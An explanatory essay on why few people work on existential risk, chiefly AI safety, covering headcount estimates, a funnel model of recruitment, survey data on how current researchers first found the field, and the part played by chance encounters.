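# How people come to work on existential risk: scarce talent, chance discovery and recruitment

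## What is the shortage, and what could explain it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. A nuclear war that killed half a billion people would be existential only if the survivors died out or could never rebuild. People who work on existential risk mostly worry about advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) calls for treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

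Work on the first of these is called AI safety. Technical researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, study how neural networks produce their outputs by examining their insides, and build monitoring to catch systems that misbehave. Others draft standards, liability rules and treaties. *Loss of control*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, also lists many supporting jobs, including information security, grantmaking, journalism and working as an executive assistant. Biosecurity specialists screen orders for synthetic DNA and monitor sewage for new pathogens. Nuclear specialists work on arms control and on preventing accidental launches. Governments and universities did much of this biosecurity and nuclear work before anyone spoke of existential risk, so it is hard to say who should be counted as working on it.

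Nearly all the evidence on recruitment comes from AI safety, which is now the largest part of the field, and from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. So a conclusion about machine-learning researchers may not hold for virologists or arms-control negotiators.

Employers in AI safety say they cannot find the people they need. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what new AI models can do. She told Business Insider that talent is the field's main bottleneck, ahead of money, according to 金融界's Chinese-language report of the interview, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR would like to be many times its present size and can raise the funds. It offers salaries of up to $503,000 and has 35 staff, compared with 31 in a count from the year before.

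### From mailing lists to government bodies

AI safety began among hobbyists. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an early participant, describes a late-1990s email list called "extropians", where people discussed nanotechnology and cryonics. The memoirist cannot remember how they found it. One member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they know, and started a separate list, SL4, for the most shocking ideas. There he argued that an AI with general, human-like abilities would be dangerous by default. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in 2000.

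Many people on the list came to agree about the danger but found that their agreement made little difference. The memoirist writes that they were "all too stupid to help", but blames bad habits of reasoning more than a lack of intelligence. Yudkowsky then wrote about those habits, first on the blog Overcoming Bias with the economist Robin Hanson and then on LessWrong, a forum that drew in a new generation.

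Universities took up the subject slowly. Oxford had its Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until 2024, and Cambridge opened a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Oxford institute, published *Superintelligence*, which made the subject more respectable to discuss. EA grew over the same years, and by the memoirist's account it then "started to eat AI safety", bringing donors and career advisers with it. Even so, one researcher remembers that in 2015 at most 30 people were doing what they would have called research on existential risk from AI.

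Then the companies building AI began to hire for safety. A group that thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the European Union set up its AI Office in 2024. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes how the subject had reached the US Congress by September 2026. A researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives and drew 159 million views. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

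### How many people do the work?

The usual figure for AI safety in 2025 is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. One FTE is the work of one full-time person, so two researchers who each work twenty hours a week count as one. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the 2022 post that explains this measure, gave a comparable figure of about 400 for that year. The same author produced the 2025 figure as an update.

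The author searched the web, partly with an AI research tool, for organisations that work on AI safety, and listed about 70 technical ones and between 45 and 50 others. The author then guessed how many staff each had from its team page, LinkedIn and publications. The guesses were 40 people for Anthropic, 50 for the European AI Office, and 75 for Britain's institute across the two lists. About three quarters of the entries have ten people or fewer. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 full-time equivalents in one row and 40 in another, until a reader pointed it out.

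The list overcounts in some places and undercounts in others. It credits one Cambridge centre with 25 people, but a researcher there thought that maybe a quarter of them did relevant work. It also leaves out anyone whose employer does not present itself as an AI safety organisation, and there seem to be many such people. Of 954 safety papers from two large machine-learning conferences in 2026, only 150 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, though an AI model did the sorting and used a broad definition of safety that includes work with little bearing on extinction. Another reader noticed that every revision of the count had raised the figures for past years, and estimated that the technical total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent.

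The jump from 400 to 1,100 may also overstate the growth, because the 2022 post set out to count researchers, while the 2025 lists include campaign groups and a grantmaker. In January 2023, 80,000 Hours also estimated that about 400 people were working directly on the problem (90% confidence interval 200 to 1,000), but it put about 800 more in complementary roles. Including them brings the total to about 1,200, which is already more than the 1,100 of two years later. The field has certainly grown, since the three main machine-learning conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, but it is much less clear how fast the workforce grew.

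Nobody seems to have made a careful count for 2026. The growth rates fitted in the 2025 count were about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for the rest, and another year at those rates would give just under 1,400 people. 80,000 Hours thinks "a few thousand" people now work on major AI risks, including some who focus on risks other than loss of control to AI systems. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between the two totals. For example, the 2025 count has OpenAI at 25 people, 15 technical and 10 in governance, while a report from 2026 puts its safety team at roughly 200. The lower total better reflects how many people belong to organisations that exist for this purpose, and the higher one how many do work that bears on it.

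The field is small on either definition. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the safety staff of the leading AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. By comparison, The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

### Four places to lose people

A workforce this small could come about in several ways, and it helps to write them as a product:

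workers = suitable people × share exposed × share converted × share selected and absorbed

Each share applies to the people who remain after the previous step. If any one of the four factors is tiny, the workforce is tiny, even if the others are large.

| Factor | What it measures | Who or what it blames for the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | How many people have the ability and temperament for the work | Nature, or education: few people could do it (the scarcity explanation) |
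| Share exposed | How many of them have had a real encounter with the idea or the community | Outreach: able people exist but have not met the problem in a serious form (the discovery explanation) |
| Share converted | How many of the exposed act on it, for example by applying for a job | The case itself, or the rival attractions of other careers |
| Share selected and absorbed | How many of those the field hires, supervises and pays | Employers who turn away good people, or a lack of posts, money and supervisors |

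Exposure has to mean more than having heard of the idea, or the Coxon post would have exposed a good part of the world in a week. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) gives an example. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had known for some time that very intelligent people feared extinction from AI, but he had thought about it far less than about climate change. He resolved to study it properly only after agreeing to advise a new safety institute. By the model's definition, he was hardly exposed until 2026.

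In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority than it had. But very few people who hold that opinion have changed jobs because of it.

Now take two imaginary worlds, and fold the last two factors into a single share who join. World A has 10,000 suitable people. Half of them have met the problem, and a fifth of those join:

10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1,000 workers

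World B has 200,000 suitable people. Only 5% have met the problem, and a tenth of those join:

200,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1,000 workers

Worlds A and B can't be distinguished by counting workers, because both have 1,000. But reaching every suitable person would increase the workforce to 2,000 in World A and 20,000 in World B. A recruiter in World A would do better to focus on people who already know about the problem, because the workforce would grow fivefold if they all joined.

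This difference depends on the share of the pool already exposed to the problem, not on the pool's size alone. Outreach can multiply the workforce by at most one over that share, which is two in World A and twenty in World B. Suppose a third world also had 200,000 suitable people, but all of them had met the problem and one in 200 had joined. It too would have 1,000 workers, but outreach would add nobody. So proving the discovery explanation requires showing that talent is unreached as well as plentiful.

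All of this assumes that later recruits join at the same rate as earlier ones, which is doubtful because the first people to find an odd idea on an obscure mailing list are likely to be the ones it suits best. If the 190,000 unreached people in World B joined at 2% instead of 10%, reaching them would bring in 3,800 workers, and the total would rise a little under fivefold instead of twentyfold. That is still far more than outreach would gain in World A, and World B would keep its advantage as long as more than one in 190 of the newcomers joined.

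The rate could also rise. Existential risk is less embarrassing to work on now that senators discuss it than it was when mainly cryonics enthusiasts did, so someone who turned away from it in 2015 may reconsider in 2026.

The factors also depend on one another. Twenty thousand recruits would need posts and supervisors, which a field of small organisations could not supply quickly. If the number of posts stayed fixed, reaching more people would only mean more applicants for the same posts, and the last factor would fall as fast as exposure rose. Outreach produces the calculated increase only where the field can grow to absorb the recruits, and a lack of senior staff to supervise newcomers may be one of the things preventing that growth.

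### Too few people, or too few exceptional ones?

How many people count as "suitable" depends on where the threshold is set. Barnes's complaint could mean that METR needs more researchers of ordinary competence, or that it needs a few people who could each start a new line of work. A field can have hundreds of applicants for a junior post and still have nobody to fill the post above it.

*The Shallow Bench* (2024), an essay by someone who works in a niche field, describes the second kind of shortage from personal experience. Asked why they hold their job, the essayist lists the only four other people who could do it. One has a new baby and will not leave London, another is busy with something more important, a third cannot get a visa, and the fourth is burned out. The essayist sees the same pattern in AI safety, where people from finance or neuroscience retrain for a few months and end up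 among the top people at top laboratories. The essay also cites a remark by the technology investor Nat Friedman that it is often more accurate to model the world as 500 people than as 8 billion.

This is a convincing description of what hiring for a senior post feels like, but it is weak evidence that the ability is rare. The essayist already knows all four candidates, so they have all been through exposure and most of the way through conversion. Anyone with the same talent who never came near the field could not be on the list. The essay starts with a science-fiction novel in which a space mission requires a gene that only one person in 7,000 carries. It presents this as a severe restriction, but more than a million people would still qualify in a world of 8 billion. The essayist's own explanation is that no mechanism exists to move the best-qualified person into the job, which has little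 to do with rarity.

Exceptional people may also be missing for reasons that do not affect everyone else, such as their better alternatives. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced a move from mathematics to AI safety, then in September set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Gowers advises. One reason for the move was fear that AI could kill everyone. The other was that the kind of mathematical research Tsimerman enjoyed no longer seemed to have much of a future. That second reason made mathematics easier to leave, which a campaign to explain AI risk to mathematicians could not have done.

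Averages are a poor guide to exceptional people, because so few of them work in the field. Suppose that one suitable person in a hundred is exceptional, and that exceptional people find and join the field at the same rates as everyone else. World A then has 100 of them and World B has 2,000, but only ten work in the field in each world. If two or three people decided differently, the field would visibly change, and one of them might found an institute that employs the next fifty. People disagree about whether ability is so unevenly spread and whether the work needs the most able people. The field can have both a general shortage and a shortage of exceptional people, and a remedy for the first, such as paying for more junior posts, may do nothing for the second.

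## How did the people now in the field first find it?

One way to study exposure is to ask people who already work on existential risk where they came across it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that funds much of the field, ran such a survey between September and November 2020 to learn which recruitment efforts were worth funding. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the respondents as mostly people involved or interested in longtermist work, which is based on the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many of them worked, or planned to work, on AI risk, biosecurity or the growth of EA itself.

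The foundation's staff found them by asking well-connected advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity, EA community-building and a few neighbouring fields to suggest names. Suitable people did priority longtermist work or were interested in it, seemed likely to do a great deal of good, had come to the advisers' notice since mid-2017, and knew EA well enough not to be surprised by a long personal questionnaire. Advisers also judged how much someone mattered by asking themselves whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than lose that person from the field for ever. The foundation invited 242 people, offered each $200, and received 217 replies to a form that probably took about three hours.

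The sample probably over-represents people who came in through friends, because it consists of people whom insiders already knew and thought well of. A virologist who had worked on pandemic prevention for twenty years without hearing of EA, for example, had almost no chance of an invitation. The response rate was excellent, at about 90%, but the few who didn't reply also seemed somewhat more likely to be at the edge of the foundation's social network.

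### Friends, websites and philosophy classes

Respondents wrote an "origin story" of a paragraph or two, then described how they first learned about EA or similar ideas. Rose read all the answers and tagged each person with up to three sources. About 15% got more than one tag, either because they couldn't say which source came first or because they had come across several at around the same time.

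The tagging took some judgement. If a friend casually recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction by Yudkowsky, and the reader loved it and then spent a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the book. Rose used the "personal contact" tag only when a friend, partner or relative was central to the story.

Even under this strict rule, personal contact was the most common route, accounting for roughly a quarter of respondents. Someone the respondent knew played at least some part in 36% of cases, or 79 of the 217. No single person appeared as the introducer in more than two stories, so a handful of gifted recruiters can't explain the pattern.

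The other routes were very mixed:

- **80,000 Hours.** Many people named its website but could not say how they had got there. Four had searched online for something about careers that do good, and two had followed a friend's recommendation.
- **Peter Singer.** Singer is a philosopher who argues that people in rich countries ought to give much more to prevent distant deaths. The tag covers only works that mention EA, such as a popular TED talk. Several respondents had read older books by Singer and discovered EA separately, later on.
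- **LessWrong and the Harry Potter story.** These brought in a somewhat larger share than they did in the general EA Survey of the same year.
- **Wait But Why.** This blog ran a long post on superintelligence, based partly on Bostrom's work, and another on careers that linked to 80,000 Hours. The foundation had not thought to include it in its list of 34 possible influences.
- **Classes.** About 4% of respondents, or nine people, first met the ideas in a course. Nearly all were university philosophy courses, and two people had taken Singer's own class at Princeton. Only one person named a computer science class.

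The last of these is surprising because so much of the field now works on machine learning. It suggests that computer science students in the 2010s were unlikely to hear about the problem from a lecturer, but nine people are too few to conclude much more than that.

The median age at first exposure was 20, and 27% of respondents were 18 or younger. On average, respondents said 16 would have been the best age for them personally. Student groups, philosophy courses and a careers website all reach people of about 20, so the median may only reflect where the outreach was, rather than the age at which people are most open to such ideas.

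Another problem is that the survey's definition of first exposure covered not only longtermism and catastrophic risk but also the general idea of using one's money and time to do as much good as possible. Someone who watched Singer's talk in 2013 and first took AI risk seriously in 2016 would be recorded as a 2013 case. This must have been common, because earlier analyses of the EA Survey suggested that about 60% of longtermists had once put some other cause first. So the recorded date of a person's first exposure to existential risk is often too early, and the recorded source may be wrong.

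### Who gets the credit for what came later?

The foundation also asked what had mattered most since respondents were teenagers. Respondents listed everything they thought had raised their expected positive impact on the world above that of their peers, then picked the four most important (a few early testers picked five). When Rose sorted the answers, organisations got roughly 40% of the credit, specific people 30%, books, blogs and other writing 15%, and meetup groups and discussion platforms 10%.

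Those percentages cover only the roughly 38% of 867 items that named a particular organisation, person, work or group. The other 62% were things like "the EA community", a supportive family or a generally altruistic outlook. The organisations' 40% is therefore about 15% of all the items, and specific people account for about 12%. The split is an incomplete guide to recruitment spending, because half or more of the listed causes had no clear connection with EA.

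The wording of the question also changed the answers. Local and student groups came fourth or seventh, depending on the measure, when respondents rated the 34 influences on the foundation's own list, but first or tied for first when they answered without a list. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second with the list and thirteenth or fifteenth without it. Respondents knew who would read their answers. In a sample of 50 forms, about a fifth of people contradicted themselves by naming an influence as one of their most important and then ranking a different one above it.

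Advisers also weighted each respondent by how valuable that person's career seemed likely to be. The weights changed the results moderately. Influences that helped many people generally also helped a large share of those with the most promising careers. OpenAI was an exception and scored much better with the weights, because its employees tended to be weighted highly and to speak well of their employer.

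Despite all this, it looks solid that the efforts differed less in their effect than the foundation's staff had thought they might. Before the survey, staff thought that a few efforts might have had more than a hundred times the effect of the others. On the measure that added up people's ratings, the best of the 34 scored about forty times as much as the worst, and none got more than a tenth of the total. University groups, however, had much more effect than other local groups, and a few universities accounted for most of the university groups' effect.

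### Hearing of an idea and acting on it

*A taxonomy of EA origin stories*, an essay based on the first EA Survey in 2014, points out that these stories usually have two parts: how someone heard of the movement and what convinced them. The survey had a separate question for each.

| Source | First heard of EA there | Important for getting involved |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 257 | 316 |
| GiveWell, which recommends charities | 42 | 267 |
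| 80,000 Hours | 41 | 150 |
| Local groups | 12 | 97 |

Respondents could give only one answer to the first question but several to the second, so the numbers in the right-hand column are bound to be larger, though how much larger varies widely. LessWrong mattered to only slightly more people than it introduced, while local groups mattered to eight times as many as they introduced. Hardly anyone discovers a movement at one of its meetings, but meetings seem to matter a good deal to people who already know about it.

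People usually find an idea by chance, when a friend mentions it, a lecturer puts it on the reading list, or a search engine returns it. Whether they then act on it depends on what they already value, whether the argument holds up against their objections, and whether they can see a job in it for someone like themselves. Leaving a good career is probably also easier for people who know others who have done it.

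Some people need very little convincing. The essayist believed the ideas of EA before hearing the name, and thinks most of the EAs they have asked did too. These people only needed to learn that others agreed with them. If many such people remain unreached, telling them about EA would take little effort and work quickly. But recruiters should be wary of assuming that everyone else will respond the same way, since these people already believed the ideas.

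Later rounds of the survey also show the difference. In 2024, 19.9% of highly engaged respondents had first heard of EA from a personal contact, compared with 15.6% of the less engaged. Asked what had been important for getting involved, 60.9% of the highly engaged named personal contact, compared with 26.5% of the less engaged. Part of this gap must be a result of engagement, because people who are deeply involved go to more events and meet more members. Still, knowing only how someone first heard of EA helps little in predicting how involved they will become.

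### How the routes have shifted

The EA Survey is much larger than Open Philanthropy's and is open to anyone in the movement. Most respondents have never worked on existential risk. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 1,912 people said where they had first heard of EA. Among those who got involved that year, 17.1% named a personal contact, 16.5% named 80,000 Hours and 15.2% named a podcast.

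Of the podcasts people specified, 59% were Sam Harris's, so his show accounted for roughly one newcomer in eleven. That year he had interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, and publicly pledged to give to effective charities. Only about 2% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had come through podcasts, but they had first heard of these ideas in 2015 on average, before podcasts became a common route.

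Across everyone who answered, old members and new, the main routes were these:

| First heard of EA through | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 16.3% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Book, article or blog post | 9% | 13.1% | 12.7% |

The long-term change is bigger than the table shows. In 2014, 39.1% of respondents had come from LessWrong and only 3 to 5% from 80,000 Hours. By 2024, LessWrong's share had fallen below 10%, while 80,000 Hours had introduced 24.6% of the newest members. Podcasts had become less common again. Singer's influence was more lasting. Rethink Priorities found his name in 17.6% of the written comments on the 2019 survey, and in 2024 he was still the author people mentioned most when a book or article had introduced them.

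Some of this shift comes from how the survey spreads. The organisers of the first round posted it on LessWrong, and in 2024 nearly a fifth of respondents arrived through a link from 80,000 Hours. Leaving those people out lowers 80,000 Hours' share from 15.8% to 11.5%, but this probably overcorrects, since the people it recruited are also the most likely to read its emails. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer people. In the comments on *EA Survey 2022*, one of the researchers noted that GiveWell was still bringing in about as many respondents as before, even though its percentage had dropped.

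Many of these people were looking for something when they found EA. Among those who came through 80,000 Hours in 2022, the most common story was that they had searched for a phrase such as "ethical careers". In 2024 researchers read 1,196 written accounts and attributed 31.2% to active outreach, such as an advertisement or a student group, and 24% to material made by EAs that people had come across by themselves. The remaining 44.8% involved neither, and included people who had heard about EA in an ordinary news story or from a friend, which is a kind of recruiting that no organisation plans.

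The age of newcomers has also risen. People in the most recent groups got involved at about 28 on average, compared with 25 in the earliest groups, and undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024. People get involved after they first hear of an idea, so these ages can't be compared directly with Open Philanthropy's median of 20. But the figures do suggest that the picture of the newcomer as a student is becoming outdated.

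In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on advanced AI. Someone who searches for an ethical career is now likely to read about AI risk almost at once, without spending years on global poverty first. People who find the argument convincing straight away could therefore enter the field sooner. But the change may also lose some people who would have been drawn in by charities that provide malaria nets and changed their minds later, as a majority of longtermists once did.

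### Routes into AI safety

The EA surveys are only an indirect guide to how people find AI safety. *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with eleven people, mostly technical researchers, about their careers. All of them at least knew of EA or the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, and most were active in one or both. Three said that *Superintelligence* had strongly influenced their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of articles by 80,000 Hours.

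Their stories are more useful than the totals because they show how much time can pass between hearing of the problem and working on it. Alex Turner read *Superintelligence* in 2017 while doing a doctorate in AI, had won an internship at a safety centre in Berkeley by 2018, and later changed research topic and supervisor. John Wentworth had known about AI safety since college but spent five years as a data scientist, growing interested in the nature of agency for its own sake. Wentworth left that job in 2018, the year safety researchers published a series of essays very close to Wentworth's private work on agency.

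Ondrej Bajgar read Wait But Why as a student and concluded that AI would be hugely important, which led to a machine learning job at IBM. While working there and going to the big AI conferences, Bajgar started to worry that the field was moving fast with little thought for the long term. The usual coding would count this as finding the field through a blog post, although Bajgar's interest turned to safety only after taking a job in the industry.

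Vael Gates was doing a doctorate in neuroscience at Berkeley when an interest in computer models of thinking led Gates to the same safety centre that Turner later joined. People there introduced Gates to EA, the rationalists and AI safety all at once.

These interviews date from about 2022, and most of the discoveries they describe happened much earlier. Evidence on more recent entrants is patchy, but video clearly matters. In early 2021 the charity AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in the field. In the comments on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser guessed from the timing of the answers that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube. Some of those viewers may have first heard of the risk elsewhere, but they were interested enough to answer a survey about working on it.

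Campaigners have since tried to reach far larger audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the British non-profit ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Nobody has reported how many viewers later applied for a job or a course.

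MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, has better data on people who did apply. In one recent round its largest sources of applicants were, in order, personal recommendations, posts on X, the introductory AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and AI safety student groups. These are the ways applicants heard of the fellowship, and many of them must have first heard of the risk well before that. About half of the people MATS accepts are students and half are working professionals, and only about a fifth are undergraduates.

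Personal recommendation still comes first on that list, perhaps partly because of the field's culture. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who described a close-knit community that has its own jargon and relies heavily on trust and reputation. Newcomers can learn about the risk from a video, but they probably need an acquaintance to explain which programmes are worth applying to.

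The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of ChatGPT, which came out two years after Open Philanthropy's survey closed and surely made more people think about advanced AI than any book did. The mathematicians Gowers and Tsimerman turned to AI safety in 2026, when they were established researchers long past the age of 20. There may now be many such cases, but no published survey has asked recent entrants about them on anything like the scale of the 2020 one.

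### The people who never arrived

All of these histories are of people who stayed in the field. Rose says the Open Philanthropy data mainly cover success stories, with very little on people who set out towards this work and gave up, or who might have started under other conditions. The interviewer of the eleven researchers similarly warns of survivorship bias, the error of judging a path only by the people who completed it.

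The error affects even the simplest reading of the results, that friends are the best recruiters. As with the workforce as a whole, the number of workers who came by one route doesn't show how many suitable people it reached. Suppose a survey finds that 50 workers first heard of the problem from a friend and 5 from a podcast. If 1,000 suitable people had heard of it from a friend and 5,000 from a podcast, then one in 20 of the first group joined and one in 1,000 of the second. The survey results would be the same if 10,000 had heard from a friend and only 50 from a podcast, but the rates would then be one in 200 and one in ten, and podcasts would be a much better investment.

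People whom the community put off are missing too. Open Philanthropy's respondents reported bad feelings and bad effects more often for rationalist organisations and writings than for others, though some of these also did a lot of good. But these respondents had joined anyway. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts who thought the field had made various mistakes, including being insular and driving people away with strange or extreme views. Everyone McLean approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews could not test whether such views had driven anyone away.

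Finding out requires asking people outside the field, and a few researchers have begun to do so. Gates later interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers, of whom only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% put existential risk first. Most of the others have presumably seen the headlines, so many may know of the idea but find other worries more pressing.

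Those two groups are hard to tell apart even with better questions. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unconcerned because nobody has shown them the argument, or they may never have looked at it because the subject seemed far-fetched.

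## How much depends on chance?

Many people in the field remember an accident that brought them into it, such as a conversation with a stranger or a book that somebody handed them. These accidents matter to recruiters only if things would have gone differently without them. Something else might have reached the person anyway, in which case luck affected at most how they entered the field and how soon.

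Someone who hears about AI risk from a stranger on a train has learned of it by luck. But if a flatmate was about to lend them *Superintelligence* anyway, the luck made no difference, and if the flatmate would have lent it five years later, the luck saved them five years. The discovery explanation requires the stronger claim that many suitable people never hear about the subject by any route.

### Lucky meetings

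One theoretical physicist had read about the alignment problem for almost a decade and thought it was the most important thing in the world, but had never seriously considered working on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had given the impression that only exceptional theorists could help. Then, at an online LessWrong gathering in 2020, the physicist happened to chat with someone who worked in AI safety. The conversation made the field sound so inadequate that a normal physicist might be useful. A little over a year later, the physicist tried out an AI safety research camp.

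In this case, chance affected when the person was persuaded, long after they first encountered the idea. Many other researchers could have corrected the same false belief, so this particular conversation seems replaceable, but nearly ten years had passed without anyone doing so.

Huw Price had also heard the argument before it moved him. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) describes sharing a taxi in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had never met anyone who found the danger so pressing, let alone anyone so practical. He was about to take up a chair in philosophy at Cambridge, where he already knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, who also worried about dangerous technologies. Price introduced the two men, and the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential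 Risk.

The taxi ride was luck for Price but much less so for Tallinn, who was spending much of his time on such conversations. In Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, he explains that he lent his reputation to arguments that people would not otherwise take seriously. Without that ride, Tallinn would probably have won over some other academic, though perhaps not one with a Cambridge chair and a friend like Rees.

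In other cases luck seems mainly to have helped people start sooner. Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI was coming and that it mattered how it went, but he did not know that anyone was working on the problem. At Harvard he met people who were, and through them got into a workshop in California. He planned to stay three days but stayed six weeks, because another participant offered him a job teaching at a machine-learning bootcamp. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a colleague at Coefficient Giving, Nadeau calls the workshop "extremely random" and a major acceleration to his career. Catherine Brewer, who also works there, guesses that having friends at Oxford who already thought about AI safety saved her about six months. The colleague who wrote the essay funds such programmes and chose the stories, so they are better evidence of how luck works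 than of how often it matters.

A six-month delay is small in a forty-year career, but it matters more if, as Tallinn puts it, the field is working "against an unknown deadline". People who discover the field late can also end up with the wrong degree. Many respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey wished they had known about EA before university because it would have changed what they studied, and only five people wished they had found it later. They may have misremembered how receptive they were as teenagers, but the point about degrees doesn't depend much on that.

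### How many chances does a person need?

A simple model helps with all three questions. Suppose someone gets *k* chances to meet the idea in a serious form, such as friends who might explain it or books that discuss it, and each chance works with probability *p*. One chance fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the chances are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

probability of at least one encounter = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

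Suppose someone has ten independent chances to come across the idea of existential risk. If each chance is 5%, the probability that they come across it at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If each chance is 20%, the probability rises to about 89%. At 20%, few people miss the idea, though which friend or book introduces them to it is still a matter of luck. So a field could be full of people who found it by accident and still have missed few others.

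In the model, whether someone would have been reached anyway also depends on how much time is allowed. On average it takes 1/*p* chances to get one that works, which is twenty chances at 5% and five at 20%. For someone who gets two chances a year, missing a lucky encounter means waiting another ten years on average at 5%, but only two and a half at 20%.

In real careers, chance events are seldom independent. Besides Nadeau, two people in the capacity-building essay came through Harvard. Gabriel Wu joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk, and members of the student AI safety group kept reminding him to apply for things. Adam Kaufman joined the AI safety group's reading course, made most of his close friends there, and met his future employer on one of the group's retreats. He thinks that one conversation with this person in a hot tub probably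 got him his current job. The course, the friends, the retreat and the conversation all depended on the group, so a student at a university without one would have missed all four.

In the extreme case, where either all of a person's friends know about the problem or none do, ten friends help no more than one, and the 40% probability falls to 5%. In a milder and more realistic case, a fifth of people might be well placed, with a 21% probability at each opportunity, and everyone else might have 1%, which still averages 5%.

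| | Share of people | Probability at each chance | Share reached after ten chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed | 20% | 21% | 91% |
| Badly placed | 80% | 1% | 10% |
| Everyone | 100% | 5% on average | 26% |

The share of people reached falls from 40% to 26% because so many encounters go to people who have already had one. About 70% of those reached come from the well-placed fifth. Most people in the field could therefore truthfully say they would have found it anyway, even though nine in ten of the badly placed never heard of it.

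### Second routes and famous universities

Open Philanthropy's survey offers two rough tests of this model. Thirteen of the 217 respondents, or 6%, described discovering two clusters of ideas independently. Some had found both LessWrong and GiveWell, for instance, and learned only later that the two were connected. Open Philanthropy hadn't asked about this, so the true rate is probably much higher. These people, at least, would probably have had another route if one had failed.

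If most people who met the idea would have been reached anyway, many of them should have met it at least twice. Suppose each person has ten independent chances to meet it. If each chance is 20%, about 70% of the people reached would meet the idea at least twice. If each is 5%, about 21% would. For this rate to be as low as 6%, each chance would have to be a little over 1%, and only about 13% of people would ever meet the idea. If the true rate is 30%, about 52% would. The thirteen cases therefore show that some people had a second route, but they leave the share of suitable people who get reached almost completely uncertain.

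The count is also too low because it leaves out second encounters with the same cluster, such as when a friend recommends a blog the respondent already reads. But respondents are probably better placed than the people who never arrived. In the table's example, 72% of the well-placed people who are reached have a second encounter, compared with 4% of the badly placed. A high rate among people in the field would therefore be weak evidence about anyone outside it.

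The other test is whether the credit clusters in a few places. Respondents named 66 local and student groups and rated how much each had helped them, with 1 point for a little, 3 for a fair amount and 10 for a lot. Open Philanthropy found that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard had 44% of the points, or 53% when people with more promising careers were given more weight. Rose gives the range as 40–55%. If place made no difference, the groups at these four universities should have had far less than half of the points.

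Some of this has more ordinary explanations. Those four groups were much older than several of the other groups, some of which only started in 2016 or later. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. The points also measure help of every kind, including help given long after someone first heard of the ideas. And universities like these admit the sort of student who might have found the field without any group.

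Undergraduate records give some support to this last explanation. In Open Philanthropy's sample, 7% had been undergraduates at MIT and 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge. MIT had only about 4,500 undergraduates and the other two roughly 12,000 each, so an MIT student was about twice as likely to end up in the survey. Yet Rose suggests that a student group at MIT could perhaps have had much more effect than it did. Many MIT students evidently came to this work without a group's help. About two thirds of all respondents had studied science, engineering or mathematics, and MIT has unusually many students in those subjects.

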